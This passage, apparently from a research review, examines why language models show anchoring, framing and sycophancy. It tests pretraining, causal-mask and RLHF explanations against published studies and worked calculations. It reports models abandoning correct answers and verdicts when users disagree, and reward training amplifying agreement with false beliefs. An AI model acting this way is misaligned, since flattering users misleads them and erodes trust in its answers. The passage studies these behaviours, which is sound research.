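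Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 5,580 such changes in the base model and 3,680 in the tuned one. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. The researchers suggest this may explain the result, though they couldn't test it. If so, a base model can learn from instruction data before instruction tuning.

Huang and Cai (2026) tracked the same kind of change across 741 checkpoints of 30 models in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own answer, then had the user state the opposite opinion. They measured how much this raised the probability that the model dropped the verdict, compared with a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps after instruction-style data was added late in pretraining. K2-Horizon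 3.7B already showed the effect at its first available checkpoint. In Apertus 8B, the measure stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27, even though the model's pretraining text included instruction-style sources.

In most of the models, the behaviour was present before the later training stages, which then strengthened or weakened it. This seems to conflict with the cue experiments, in which most base models almost never followed the cue. But those experiments counted only complete switches from a correct answer to the suggested one, while Huang and Cai measured any change in probability.

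Training after pretraining strongly influenced which questions a model gave way on when the user disagreed. In one item, the narrator admits to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user's disagreement raised the probability of dropping the planted verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own tuned model, although both started from Llama-3.1 8B. After Huang and Cai accounted for the answers without pressure, the base model's pattern removed at most 15 percent of the error in predicting which questions were affected across six released models, while a checkpoint from the model's own preference training removed 85 to 98 percent.

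This limits how far the cross-tuning result generalises. A shared base may give models similar overall bias profiles but still leave them vulnerable on different questions. Huang and Cai also describe an anonymous 2026 study more closely related to framing. It tracked OLMo-2 through pretraining and found that a suggested answer began to influence the model within a few billion tokens. Leading questions still affected the model's answers on particular items after the researchers accounted for its answers to neutral versions.

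Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied a different kind of bias, giving the same answer repeatedly when many would do. They asked OLMo-3 7B to make 4,442 choices, such as naming a random butterfly, 30 times each. They then placed each request in 30 everyday scenarios to see whether the favourite answer persisted. The pretrained model had a favourite that persisted on 9.8 percent of requests and a favourite that did not persist on 8.0 percent. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 10.8 and 25.0 percent, and after all later training they were 12.6 and 38.9 percent. Tuning mostly added favourites that depended on the wording, while the share of persistent favourites changed little.

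Vo and colleagues could sometimes trace an answer to a training example. When asked for a random number, the pretrained model always answered 1, but the tuned model answered 42 in 73 percent of runs. The tuning data contained a request for a random number with 42 as the response. Most tendencies had no such obvious source, and Vo and colleagues suspect that these tendencies came from patterns spread over many examples.

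To trace anchoring to a pattern of that kind, researchers would have to edit the pretraining corpus. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different texts but rejected it as too expensive. The experiment may be affordable with a smaller model, since a high anchor raised the estimates of even GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 50 times smaller than OLMo-7B. Researchers could train copies of such a model on text without accounts of anchoring experiments, on text without haggling and guesswork, or on text in which nearby numbers no longer help to predict the answer. If only the last change weakened anchoring, the bias would come from the generally useful habit of using nearby numbers to predict text, not from imitating human error.

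## Does reading from left to right make anchoring unavoidable?

Nearly all the models in these studies use a causal mask and were trained on human text. Under the causal-mask hypothesis, one-way reading is enough to produce anchoring, whatever text a model learned from. If so, no change to the training data could remove it. The hypothesis builds on a real effect in simple networks, where the mask gives early tokens more influence than late ones.

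### How a mask can favour early tokens

If each token in an eight-token prompt divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier tokens, token 1 can attend only to itself, token 2 gives half its attention to token 1, and token 8 gives an eighth to every token. The model predicts the next token from the last position, so each token's influence on the prediction depends on how much of its information reaches position 8.

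After one layer, position 8 holds an equal mixture of all eight tokens. In the second layer it again takes an eighth from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures too. Position 1 still holds only token 1, position 2 is half token 1, position 3 is a third token 1, and so on. Only position 8 contains any of token 8. The shares that reach position 8 are therefore

token 1: 1/8 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 0.34

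token 8: 1/8 · 1/8 ≈ 0.016

The table gives the share for every token. The last column adds a residual connection, which is explained below.

| Token | One layer (%) | Two layers (%) | Three layers (%) | Two layers with residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 34.0 | 55.7 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
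| 6 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 31.6 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In a network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows, even if attention is not uniform. This limit does not depend on what the tokens mean.

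They also trained small attention-only networks to look up the label of an item in a list of eight. In training, the right answer was equally likely to be at any position. In the tests, the same item appeared at two positions and only one of its labels counted as correct, so a difference in accuracy between the two positions showed which one the network was biased toward. Deeper networks were more strongly biased toward earlier positions.

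The training data also affected which positions the networks favoured. When the right answer in training was always at the start or the end of the list, a network with a causal mask but no separate information about position learned to favour only the start. Networks given separate information about position learned to favour both ends, with or without the mask. They were also worse at finding answers in the middle, as larger language models are on long texts.

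### What pulls the other way

Transformers usually have positional encodings, which give attention some information about where tokens stand. One kind, the decay mask, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Another, called RoPE, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, which has a similar but weaker effect. Both favour recent tokens within each layer, while the causal mask keeps favouring early ones across layers. For the decay mask, Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the most influential token stands at a distance of about

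x = t / (e^m − 1)

where t is the number of layers and m is the penalty per token of distance. With a penalty of 0.5, the most influential token is about 15 places back after 10 layers and 46 places back after 30.

Their theorem also leaves out residual connections. In a real transformer, each layer adds the output of attention to what a position already holds instead of replacing it. The last column of the table assumes that each layer keeps half of the old content and takes half from attention. Token 8 then supplies 32 percent of what reaches the last position and token 1 supplies 15 percent, so the ranking is reversed after two layers.

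With a fixed half-and-half mixture, the first token would still dominate in a deep enough network. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimated the actual mixture in each layer of ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. It also measured how strongly the model's next-token prediction responded to small changes in each token, averaged over many texts. This influence did not collapse onto the first token and was often U-shaped, with more weight at the start and end of the text than in the middle.

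They calculated how far the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The average distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 for the fixed half-and-half mixture, and 0.09 for the estimated mixtures. Strengthening or weakening the attention part of six models also shifted influence toward earlier or later tokens as the theory predicted, in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that architecture shapes position bias, but in real models the bias reflects a balance of several forces, not a simple advantage for whatever comes first. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) also reports that position bias depends mainly on the model, with some variation between languages.

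### Three impossibility theorems

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Bias by Necessity*. They present three theorems according to which causal masking makes primacy bias (favouring early information), anchoring and order dependence mathematically unavoidable. They assume that the model has a causal mask, that attention weights are never negative, that at least one token attends to an earlier one, and that the model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

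They start from positional privilege, the total attention a position receives from itself and all later positions, summed over layers. According to their lemma, privilege always falls from one position to the next. The lemma holds for uniform attention but can fail when attention favours recent tokens, as in this one-layer example.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from token 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
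| Attention from token 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Attention from token 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Privilege | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

The example satisfies the assumptions about attention and masking, yet the second token has more privilege than the first. The proof doesn't account for such cases because it cancels later tokens' attention to two positions as if the amounts were always equal. The first position can never have less privilege than the last, because token 1 can attend only to itself and so receives a full unit of its own attention in every layer, while the last token receives attention only from itself. This has no bearing on how much either token affects the answer.

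The proof of Theorem 1, which states that primacy bias is unavoidable, shows only that some reordering of some prompt changes the probability of some output. This already follows from the assumption that output depends on position. Any useful language model has this property, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. The proof also doesn't show that early items have more influence. Wu, Guo and Yiu define primacy bias as any difference in output when the input is reversed, so a model that always chose the last item on a list would count as having it.

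According to Theorem 2, a model's answer always carries at least some minimum amount of information about an anchor that came before the question. The measure is mutual information, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about which anchor was in the prompt. It is given here in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If a prompt contains one of two equally likely anchors and the model copies it, the answer carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the answer is the same after both anchors, it carries none. If the model gives a high answer 60 percent of the time after the high anchor and 40 percent of the time after the low one, the answer carries about 0.02 nats.

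According to the proof, the question's tokens attend to the anchor, so some of the anchor's content enters the model's internal state and must affect the answer. The last step doesn't follow, because later layers can ignore or cancel what attention brings in. Further processing can only preserve or lose information about the anchor, so the amount in the model's final state is an upper limit on what the answer reveals, not a minimum. When Zhang and Ma asked Qwen 2.5 Max how many countries Africa has, it almost always gave the correct number, so its answers carried almost no information about the anchors.

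Wu, Guo and Yiu illustrate their minimum with 32 layers, an average attention of 0.05 to the anchor, and 2 nats of information in the values that attention passes on:

32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats

But each item in the paper's experiment has only two possible anchors, so an answer can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about the anchor. Carrying 3.2 nats would require at least 25 possible anchors. The paper describes its 3.2-nat minimum as a rough estimate and not a tight bound, but the figure is wrong because it exceeds the maximum possible value.

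Even a valid proof that some information about the anchor reaches the answer would not establish anchoring, because an answer that moves away from the anchor also carries information about it. The proof would not show that the causal mask is responsible either, because the argument requires only that tokens in the question attend to the anchor, and this also happens in models that read in both directions.

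Theorem 3 is about the cost of removing dependence on order by running the model on every order of the input and averaging the answers. Eight items have 40,320 orders, and the number grows factorially. A random sample of orders is cheaper. According to the theorem, the remaining error after k samples is at most 1/(2√k), so 2,500 samples would bring it down to 0.01, whatever the number of items. (Wu, Guo and Yiu put the worst case at around 10,000, but their formula gives 2,500.)

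Sorting the items alphabetically before each call would also give the same answer for every order, and it would take only one run, although items early in the alphabet might then have an advantage. But neither averaging nor sorting removes an anchor. If a prompt consists of a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 64, a background sentence and a question, all six orders contain the number 64. A model that copied 64 every time would be unaffected by order but still completely anchored.

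### Tests on models and people

Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested twelve models of the GPT-4 generation, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The models read an anchor and then estimated a quantity, such as the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica, for which the anchor was 15°F or 85°F. The anchor appeared in one of eight sentences, and the other seven gave background information. Each model had 200 trials, an average of 25 for each position of the anchor. They report overall anchoring rates from 38 percent for Mistral-Large to 51 percent for Llama-3-70B.

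Anchors had a stronger effect when they came earlier. An exponential decline fit the data better (R² = 0.89) than a power law (0.81) or a straight line (0.74). This is evidence that position can change the strength of anchoring, at least in these older models. But none of the curves allowed for a second peak near the end, which the U-shaped profiles in Herasimchyk and colleagues' work would suggest. We also can't tell from the fit whether the mask caused the decline, because every model tested had one.

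They then used the fitted decline to predict how much position should matter for people, on the theory that human working memory also handles information one piece at a time. The formula is

d = κ · (1 − e^(−βL))

where d is the predicted effect size (Cohen's d), β is the rate of decline in the models, 0.0127, and L is the capacity of working memory, taken to be 4. The part in brackets comes to only 0.05. To reach the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, κ has to be between about 7 and 11, and its value comes from earlier research on human anchoring. The models therefore contributed little to the size of the prediction.

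Two preregistered experiments with 464 people followed. In one, 289 people made eight estimates each, with the anchor either before or after some background information. The anchor had a stronger effect when it came first. Estimates then covered 51 percent of the distance from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68 percent when it came later. Wu, Guo and Yiu report an effect size of 0.52, which is inside their predicted range. However, their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, and their test statistic implies at least 0.75, both above the range.

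In the other experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a number with two or six digits. Remembering the longer number increased the advantage of early anchors. The effect of position was also larger in people with low working-memory capacity (d = 0.61) than in those with high capacity (d = 0.24). The paper reports a correlation of −0.38 between capacity and the position effect, but it isn't clear how this was calculated, since each person saw anchors in only one of the two positions.

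These experiments are evidence about human memory. People don't have a causal mask, so similar results in people and models show at most that two different systems both give early information an advantage.

### Anchoring as a sensible shortcut

Wu, Guo and Yiu connect their theorems to resource-rational accounts of human anchoring, which hold that a biased estimate can be the best one a person can reach in limited time. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled estimation as a random search that starts from an initial value. *Pause before action* summarises the model as one in which a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and is more likely to accept it if the new value is more plausible. The starting value matters less with each step, but each step takes time, which gives the person a reason to stop early.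 The estimate then stays too close to the starting value, which is what Tversky and Kahneman called insufficient adjustment.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the anchor is 30 points from the true value and each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. If each point of error costs 1 and each step costs 2, the total cost after t steps is

30 · 0.8^t + 2t

This is lowest at five steps, which leave an error of about 10 points toward the anchor. If the penalty per step is 4 instead of 2, two steps are best and the error is about 19 points. If the penalty for errors doubles and the penalty per step stays at 2, nine steps are best and the error falls to 4 points.

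Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in two experiments. People adjusted less when taking time was penalized and more when errors were, whether they had produced the anchor themselves or received it. Other human evidence fits less well. If limited mental capacity cuts adjustment short, people with more capacity should anchor less, but *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* found no direct relationship between anchoring and measures of cognitive ability, and cites several earlier studies with the same result. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that waking people at night did not increase their anchoring.

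This account is hard to apply to a language model that answers at once. The model runs through the same number of layers for every token, and nothing suggests that it starts at the anchor and stops adjusting when further steps would take too much computation. Theorem 3 doesn't support the account either, because the computation it describes is for averaging over orders, and a model doesn't need a factorial number of runs to ignore a sentence about a slot machine.

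Reasoning models are a closer match, since they can use more or less text on a question. If the account is right, they should anchor less as they write more. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reasoning models anchored less than other models in price negotiations, but the two groups may differ in more than the length of their reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that anchoring persisted when the same models had larger reasoning budgets. Models in that study generally moved in the opposite direction to human biases, except on anchoring.

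### Position bias and anchoring are different problems

Position bias means that a model's answer depends on where information appears in the prompt, while anchoring means that the answer is pulled toward a number that should have no influence on it. A model can have either bias without the other. A model judging two equally good essays has a position bias if it prefers the first one, even if it ignores every random number in its prompt. A model that repeats the slot machine's number wherever it appears in the prompt is anchoring without position bias.

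An early position could make an anchor stronger, as it seems to have done in the twelve older models, but in many anchoring tests the anchor isn't especially early. In the benchmark that Itzhak and colleagues used, the prompt describes a manager and a decision, then gives the anchor and asks the question. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, the semantic anchors come in the turn before the final question. If these models simply gave too much weight to the start of the prompt, they would overweight the description of the manager more than the anchor.

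The mask also can't explain why some models anchor more strongly than others. The six models in *Anchors in the Machine* all read from left to right, but they anchored to very different degrees. The mask may still contribute to anchoring in all of them.

A more plausible version of the hypothesis is that causal models anchor because they process the number before the question. The representation of the slot machine's 64 can't include the fact that the number is irrelevant to the later question about Gandhi's age, so the model has to discount the number later, while it processes the question or writes the answer. This explanation doesn't require early tokens to have an advantage. If it is right, a model that reads the anchor and the question together should anchor less.

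### Models that read in both directions

T5's encoder reads the whole prompt without a causal mask, and its decoder writes the answer from left to right. The appendix to the cross-tuning paper by Itzhak and colleagues gives separate anchoring scores for T5 and the causal model OLMo.

| Model and instruction data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Developers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (causal), Tulu-2 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
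| OLMo (causal), Flan | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 | – |
| T5 (bidirectional encoder), Flan | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| T5 (bidirectional encoder), Tulu-2 | 0.28 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.18 | – |

Five of the six T5 models scored 0.10 or more, compared with two of the six OLMo models. The developers' own T5 scored 0.33, and their OLMo scored 0.06. The T5 models showed anchoring even though they read the anchor and the question together, so anchoring doesn't require a causal mask over the prompt. T5's decoder does have a causal mask, but it applies only to the answer's tokens, and the decoder can use the entire prompt from the start.

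T5 and OLMo also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't show that reading in both directions makes anchoring worse. The scores vary considerably with the random seed, and one T5 model showed no anchoring. Still, the causal-mask hypothesis predicts the opposite result, with more anchoring in OLMo than in T5. Wu, Guo and Yiu recommend pairing causal models with bidirectional encoders because, they argue, the encoders lack primacy bias, but they didn't test any encoders.

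Diffusion language models would allow a more modern comparison. They start with a row of blank tokens in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps, and every token can attend to every other. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) studied two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, alongside the causal models Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. (The masks in the title are the blank tokens, not causal masks.) Each prompt contained ten examples of a task, such as picking the adjective from three words, and 40 examples of an unrelated task about numbers. The researchers moved the block of relevant examples to different positions in the prompt and measured accuracy on a final question.

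Causal models often do best when the relevant material is at the start or the end. The diffusion models did best when it was right before the question and worse the further away it was, with no strong advantage for the start. This supports the view that the causal mask contributes to the preference for early material. When the researchers moved the question, the preferred position moved with it, so the diffusion models still have a position bias, but it favours text near the blank they are filling in. The evidence is less clear when influence is measured through small changes to the input, because all the models then showed some U-shape, though it was flatter in the diffusion models.

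These experiments measure whether a model finds useful examples among useless ones, not whether an irrelevant number moves its estimate. Nobody seems to have published an anchoring test on a diffusion language model yet. Researchers could easily run the slot-machine questions on LLaDA and Llama3-8B, which have similar architectures, placing the irrelevant number sometimes far from the question and sometimes next to it. LLaDA is a better choice than Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a causal model, and could have inherited its anchoring. Every run would need the same number of blank tokens, since Piskorz and colleagues found that extra blanks alone make LLaDA less accurate. If LLaDA anchored about as much as Llama when the irrelevant number was next to the question, the causal mask would be an unlikely cause. If LLaDA anchored much less, the difference could still come from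 its training data or training objective, and researchers would need to train two models on the same text, one with the causal mask and one without.

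## Does training on human preferences amplify raters' biases?

The third proposed cause is RLHF. According to the rater-bias hypothesis, raters prefer responses that share their biases, and training makes the model produce more such responses. The model could even end up more biased than its raters, because RLHF can turn a slight preference into a strong one.

### How a slight preference grows

A reward model learns from choices between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

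P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give 50 percent. Turned around, the formula gives the difference that fits a known preference:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a user states a false belief, response A agrees with it, and response B corrects it. If raters prefer A 55 percent of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Developers then train the language model to maximise

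average reward − λ · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ is the penalty weight. Without a penalty, the best strategy would be to agree every time. With it, the best strategy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For two responses, this means

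new odds = old odds · e^((r_A − r_B)/λ)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is about 2, so the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training agrees 88 percent of the time afterward. The table shows results for other penalty weights and for a model that starts out agreeing 10 percent of the time.

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Agrees after starting at 50% (%) | Agrees after starting at 10% (%) |
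|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 50.5 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 55.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 59.9 | 14.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 73.2 | 23.3 |
| 0.1 | 7.44 | 88.1 | 45.3 |
| 0.04 | 151 | 99.3 | 94.4 |

At a penalty weight of 1, the model that started at 50 percent agrees exactly as often as raters preferred agreement, so the reward model has not exaggerated their bias. The second step amplifies it when the penalty is small, while a penalty weight above 1 leaves this model less biased than its raters. These values assume that the rewards keep their original scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

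The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the choices exactly, that training finds the best strategy, and that the two responses differ only in whether they agree. If raters also value accuracy, the correction earns some reward for it, and training can amplify that preference by the same mechanism that amplifies a bias. For example, if accuracy is worth 0.30 and agreement 0.20, the correction is ahead by 0.10, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the model's rate of agreement falls from 50 to 27 percent.

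*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that this result generalizes to many possible responses. Agreement increases if the agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(r/λ) than the correcting ones. When the penalty is very large, this is equivalent to comparing average rewards.

Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, training can make a model agree either more or less often. Suppose 80 percent of a model's agreeing responses beat a correction 70 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent are crude flattery and win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 56 percent of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.24 below the correction's, because reward is on a logarithmic scale and the flattery's very low win rate pulls the average down sharply. With a very large penalty, the model would agree slightly less often after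 training. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it would drop the crude flattery, keep the other agreeing responses, and agree almost every time.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first large analysis of real preference data. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices collected by the AI company Anthropic. A statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the workers' choices on 71 percent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

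With the other features held equal, whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response a worker chose. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the 55 percent in the example is realistic. The workers also tended to prefer truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. This reward model had been trained on both human and AI judgments. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers who compared endorsements with explained corrections also chose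 the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception and couldn't look anything up, so some of them may have found the false answer convincing.

In a newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted warranted and unwarranted agreement with the user separately. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The last column of the table excludes ties.

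| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more (%) | Equally (%) | Less (%) | More agreeable response wins, without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 59 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 52 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and conclude that it undermines the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But by the formula above, a 59 percent preference would be enough to teach them this. It implies a reward gap of about 0.36, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 35 at a penalty weight of 0.1. The better argument against the simple explanation is that much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both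 HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, counting ties.

For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. A model could learn to agree too much even from data in which most agreement is deserved, if the reward model learns to reward agreement whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a model on the human choices to test it.

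The large margin in Chatbot Arena fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. However, the three datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and responses, so the comparison can't show whether shared mistakes explain the large margin.

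### Does the reward model predict the change?

Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to optimise against a reward model. It involves generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. When Sharma and colleagues did this with up to 32 responses, two of their three kinds of sycophancy became less common. But two kinds became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so reinforcement learning can't have caused all of it.

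Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or doubts the model's answer, then scored the responses with public reward models trained on human choices. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Sycophancy rose with N on these prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

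This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it also shows that correction earned more reward on most of the prompts. The proportions are less certain than the overall pattern, because a system prompt told the model which kind of response to write, and the two kinds may also differ in style, which could affect their rewards.

### Which training stage adds the sycophancy?

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the same kind of raters' choices without a separate reward model. If preference training is the main source of sycophancy, a model's sycophancy should change most during this stage.

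*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that training on human preferences generally doesn't amplify raters' biases. The study compared checkpoints from three model families on several measures of sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning usually increased sycophancy the most, while the preference stages added little or nothing. In one comparison on OLMo 3, sycophancy rose 8.0 points during supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 during DPO and 11.7 during the final stage. Raters' tastes can't directly explain that largest rise, because the final stage rewards answers that a program can check.

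But sycophancy can fall as well as rise from one training stage to the next. In SmolLM3, a small open model, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of giving way to wrong answers from 24.5 to 53.4 percent. The base model's rate was even higher, so training between the base model and supervised fine-tuning had lowered it first.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite result for DPO. In OLMo-3-7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and then held steady. The two studies measured sycophancy differently, which may explain the conflict, and neither provides a general estimate of DPO's effect.

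Human raters may have had little to do with the doubling. OLMo 3's developers made its preference pairs in two ways, by having a GPT model judge responses and by "delta learning", which pairs responses from two models and treats one model's as the better. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full effect, while the delta-learning pairs alone produced more than the full effect. The more sycophantic the preferred model was compared with the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Preference training can therefore pass on a bias that no rater chose, because it amplifies whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

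Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested preference training with a language model in place of human raters. The model scored responses against criteria based on a value such as empathy or social harmony, and they trained Llama 3.2 3B on its scores. For each of 20 values, one version of the criteria rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained to show the opposite. The rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

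The growth is what we would expect if training amplified the bias, but 3 points is a small effect. The researchers had also picked values that were likely to favour sycophancy, and when they used 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

Huang and Cai mention further evidence from an anonymous 2026 study. Base models mostly kept a correct answer when a user challenged it without suggesting another, but their post-trained versions gave way. This suggests that post-training teaches models to give up correct answers when challenged this way, but it doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training is responsible.

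### Giving doubtful choices less weight

If raters' biases do reach the model, one response is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this with a rationality parameter, β, in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B))

This is the ordinary formula when β is 1. When β is 0, the rater chooses at random, so the choice gives no information about the rewards. The rationality parameter β affects how the reward model learns from choices, while the separate penalty weight λ, which the researchers kept at 0.04, limits how far the language model then moves.

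They set β separately for each choice. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that bias influenced the choice, and then

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and the threshold θ was 0.4. β falls from 0.95 at an estimate of 0.3, where the choice counts almost fully, to 0.05 at an estimate of 0.5, where it hardly counts.

The estimate concerns the response the rater chose, not whether the question invites bias. A rater who picks the sound answer to a question that invites bias provides especially useful information, which would be lost if the whole question were discounted. On a small set of 205 questions, a model trained in the ordinary way gave the unbiased answer 9.9 percent of the time. The figure was 9.4 percent with discounting by question and 54.6 percent with discounting by the chosen response.

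The main experiment used 29 of the 30 biases in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. The researchers reduced each question to its most and least biased options. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased option as preferred in a fixed share of the training pairs. Before training, Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. The table shows how often it did so after training.

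| Biased to unbiased choices | Ordinary RLHF (%) | Weighted by rationality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3:1 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5:1 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Ordinary RLHF amplified the raters' bias. When simulated raters preferred the biased answer 3 to 1, they chose the unbiased answer a quarter of the time, but the trained model gave it only 1.8 percent of the time. The derivation predicts a much larger effect. A 3-to-1 preference is a reward gap of ln 3, and dividing that by 0.04 multiplies the odds of the biased answer by 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. Actual training moved the model in the predicted direction, but much less far.

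Lowering β for every choice at once didn't help, because it only changes the scale of the rewards and leaves the biased answer ahead. Weighting each choice separately worked where the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary RLHF. For the four where it was less than 55 percent accurate, the gain was at most 1 percentage point.

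It is unclear what the human choices contribute. The judge could pick out the more biased answer in 82 percent of pairs, and the experiment doesn't include a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, which might have done as well. Real raters' mistakes would also be less regular than those of the simulated raters, and researchers would rarely have an answer key to check which choices were biased.

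### A weaker case for anchoring and framing

Agreement with the user fits the rater-bias hypothesis well because a rater can see it in a single response and reward it. A framing effect shows only across two prompts, and a rater normally sees only one. Raters could therefore pass on the effect only if framing influenced their own judgments. For example, they might prefer a response that advises against an investment when the prompt gives a 40 percent chance of failure, but an encouraging response when it gives a 60 percent chance of success. The reward model would then learn to score different advice higher for the same odds.

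Anchoring could spread in a similar way. A rater who has just read that a slot machine stopped on 64 might find it more believable that Gandhi died at 70 than at 78, his actual age at death. Raters who know the answer or can look it up should be harder to mislead. Nobody seems to have measured whether anchors and frames change which responses raters choose.

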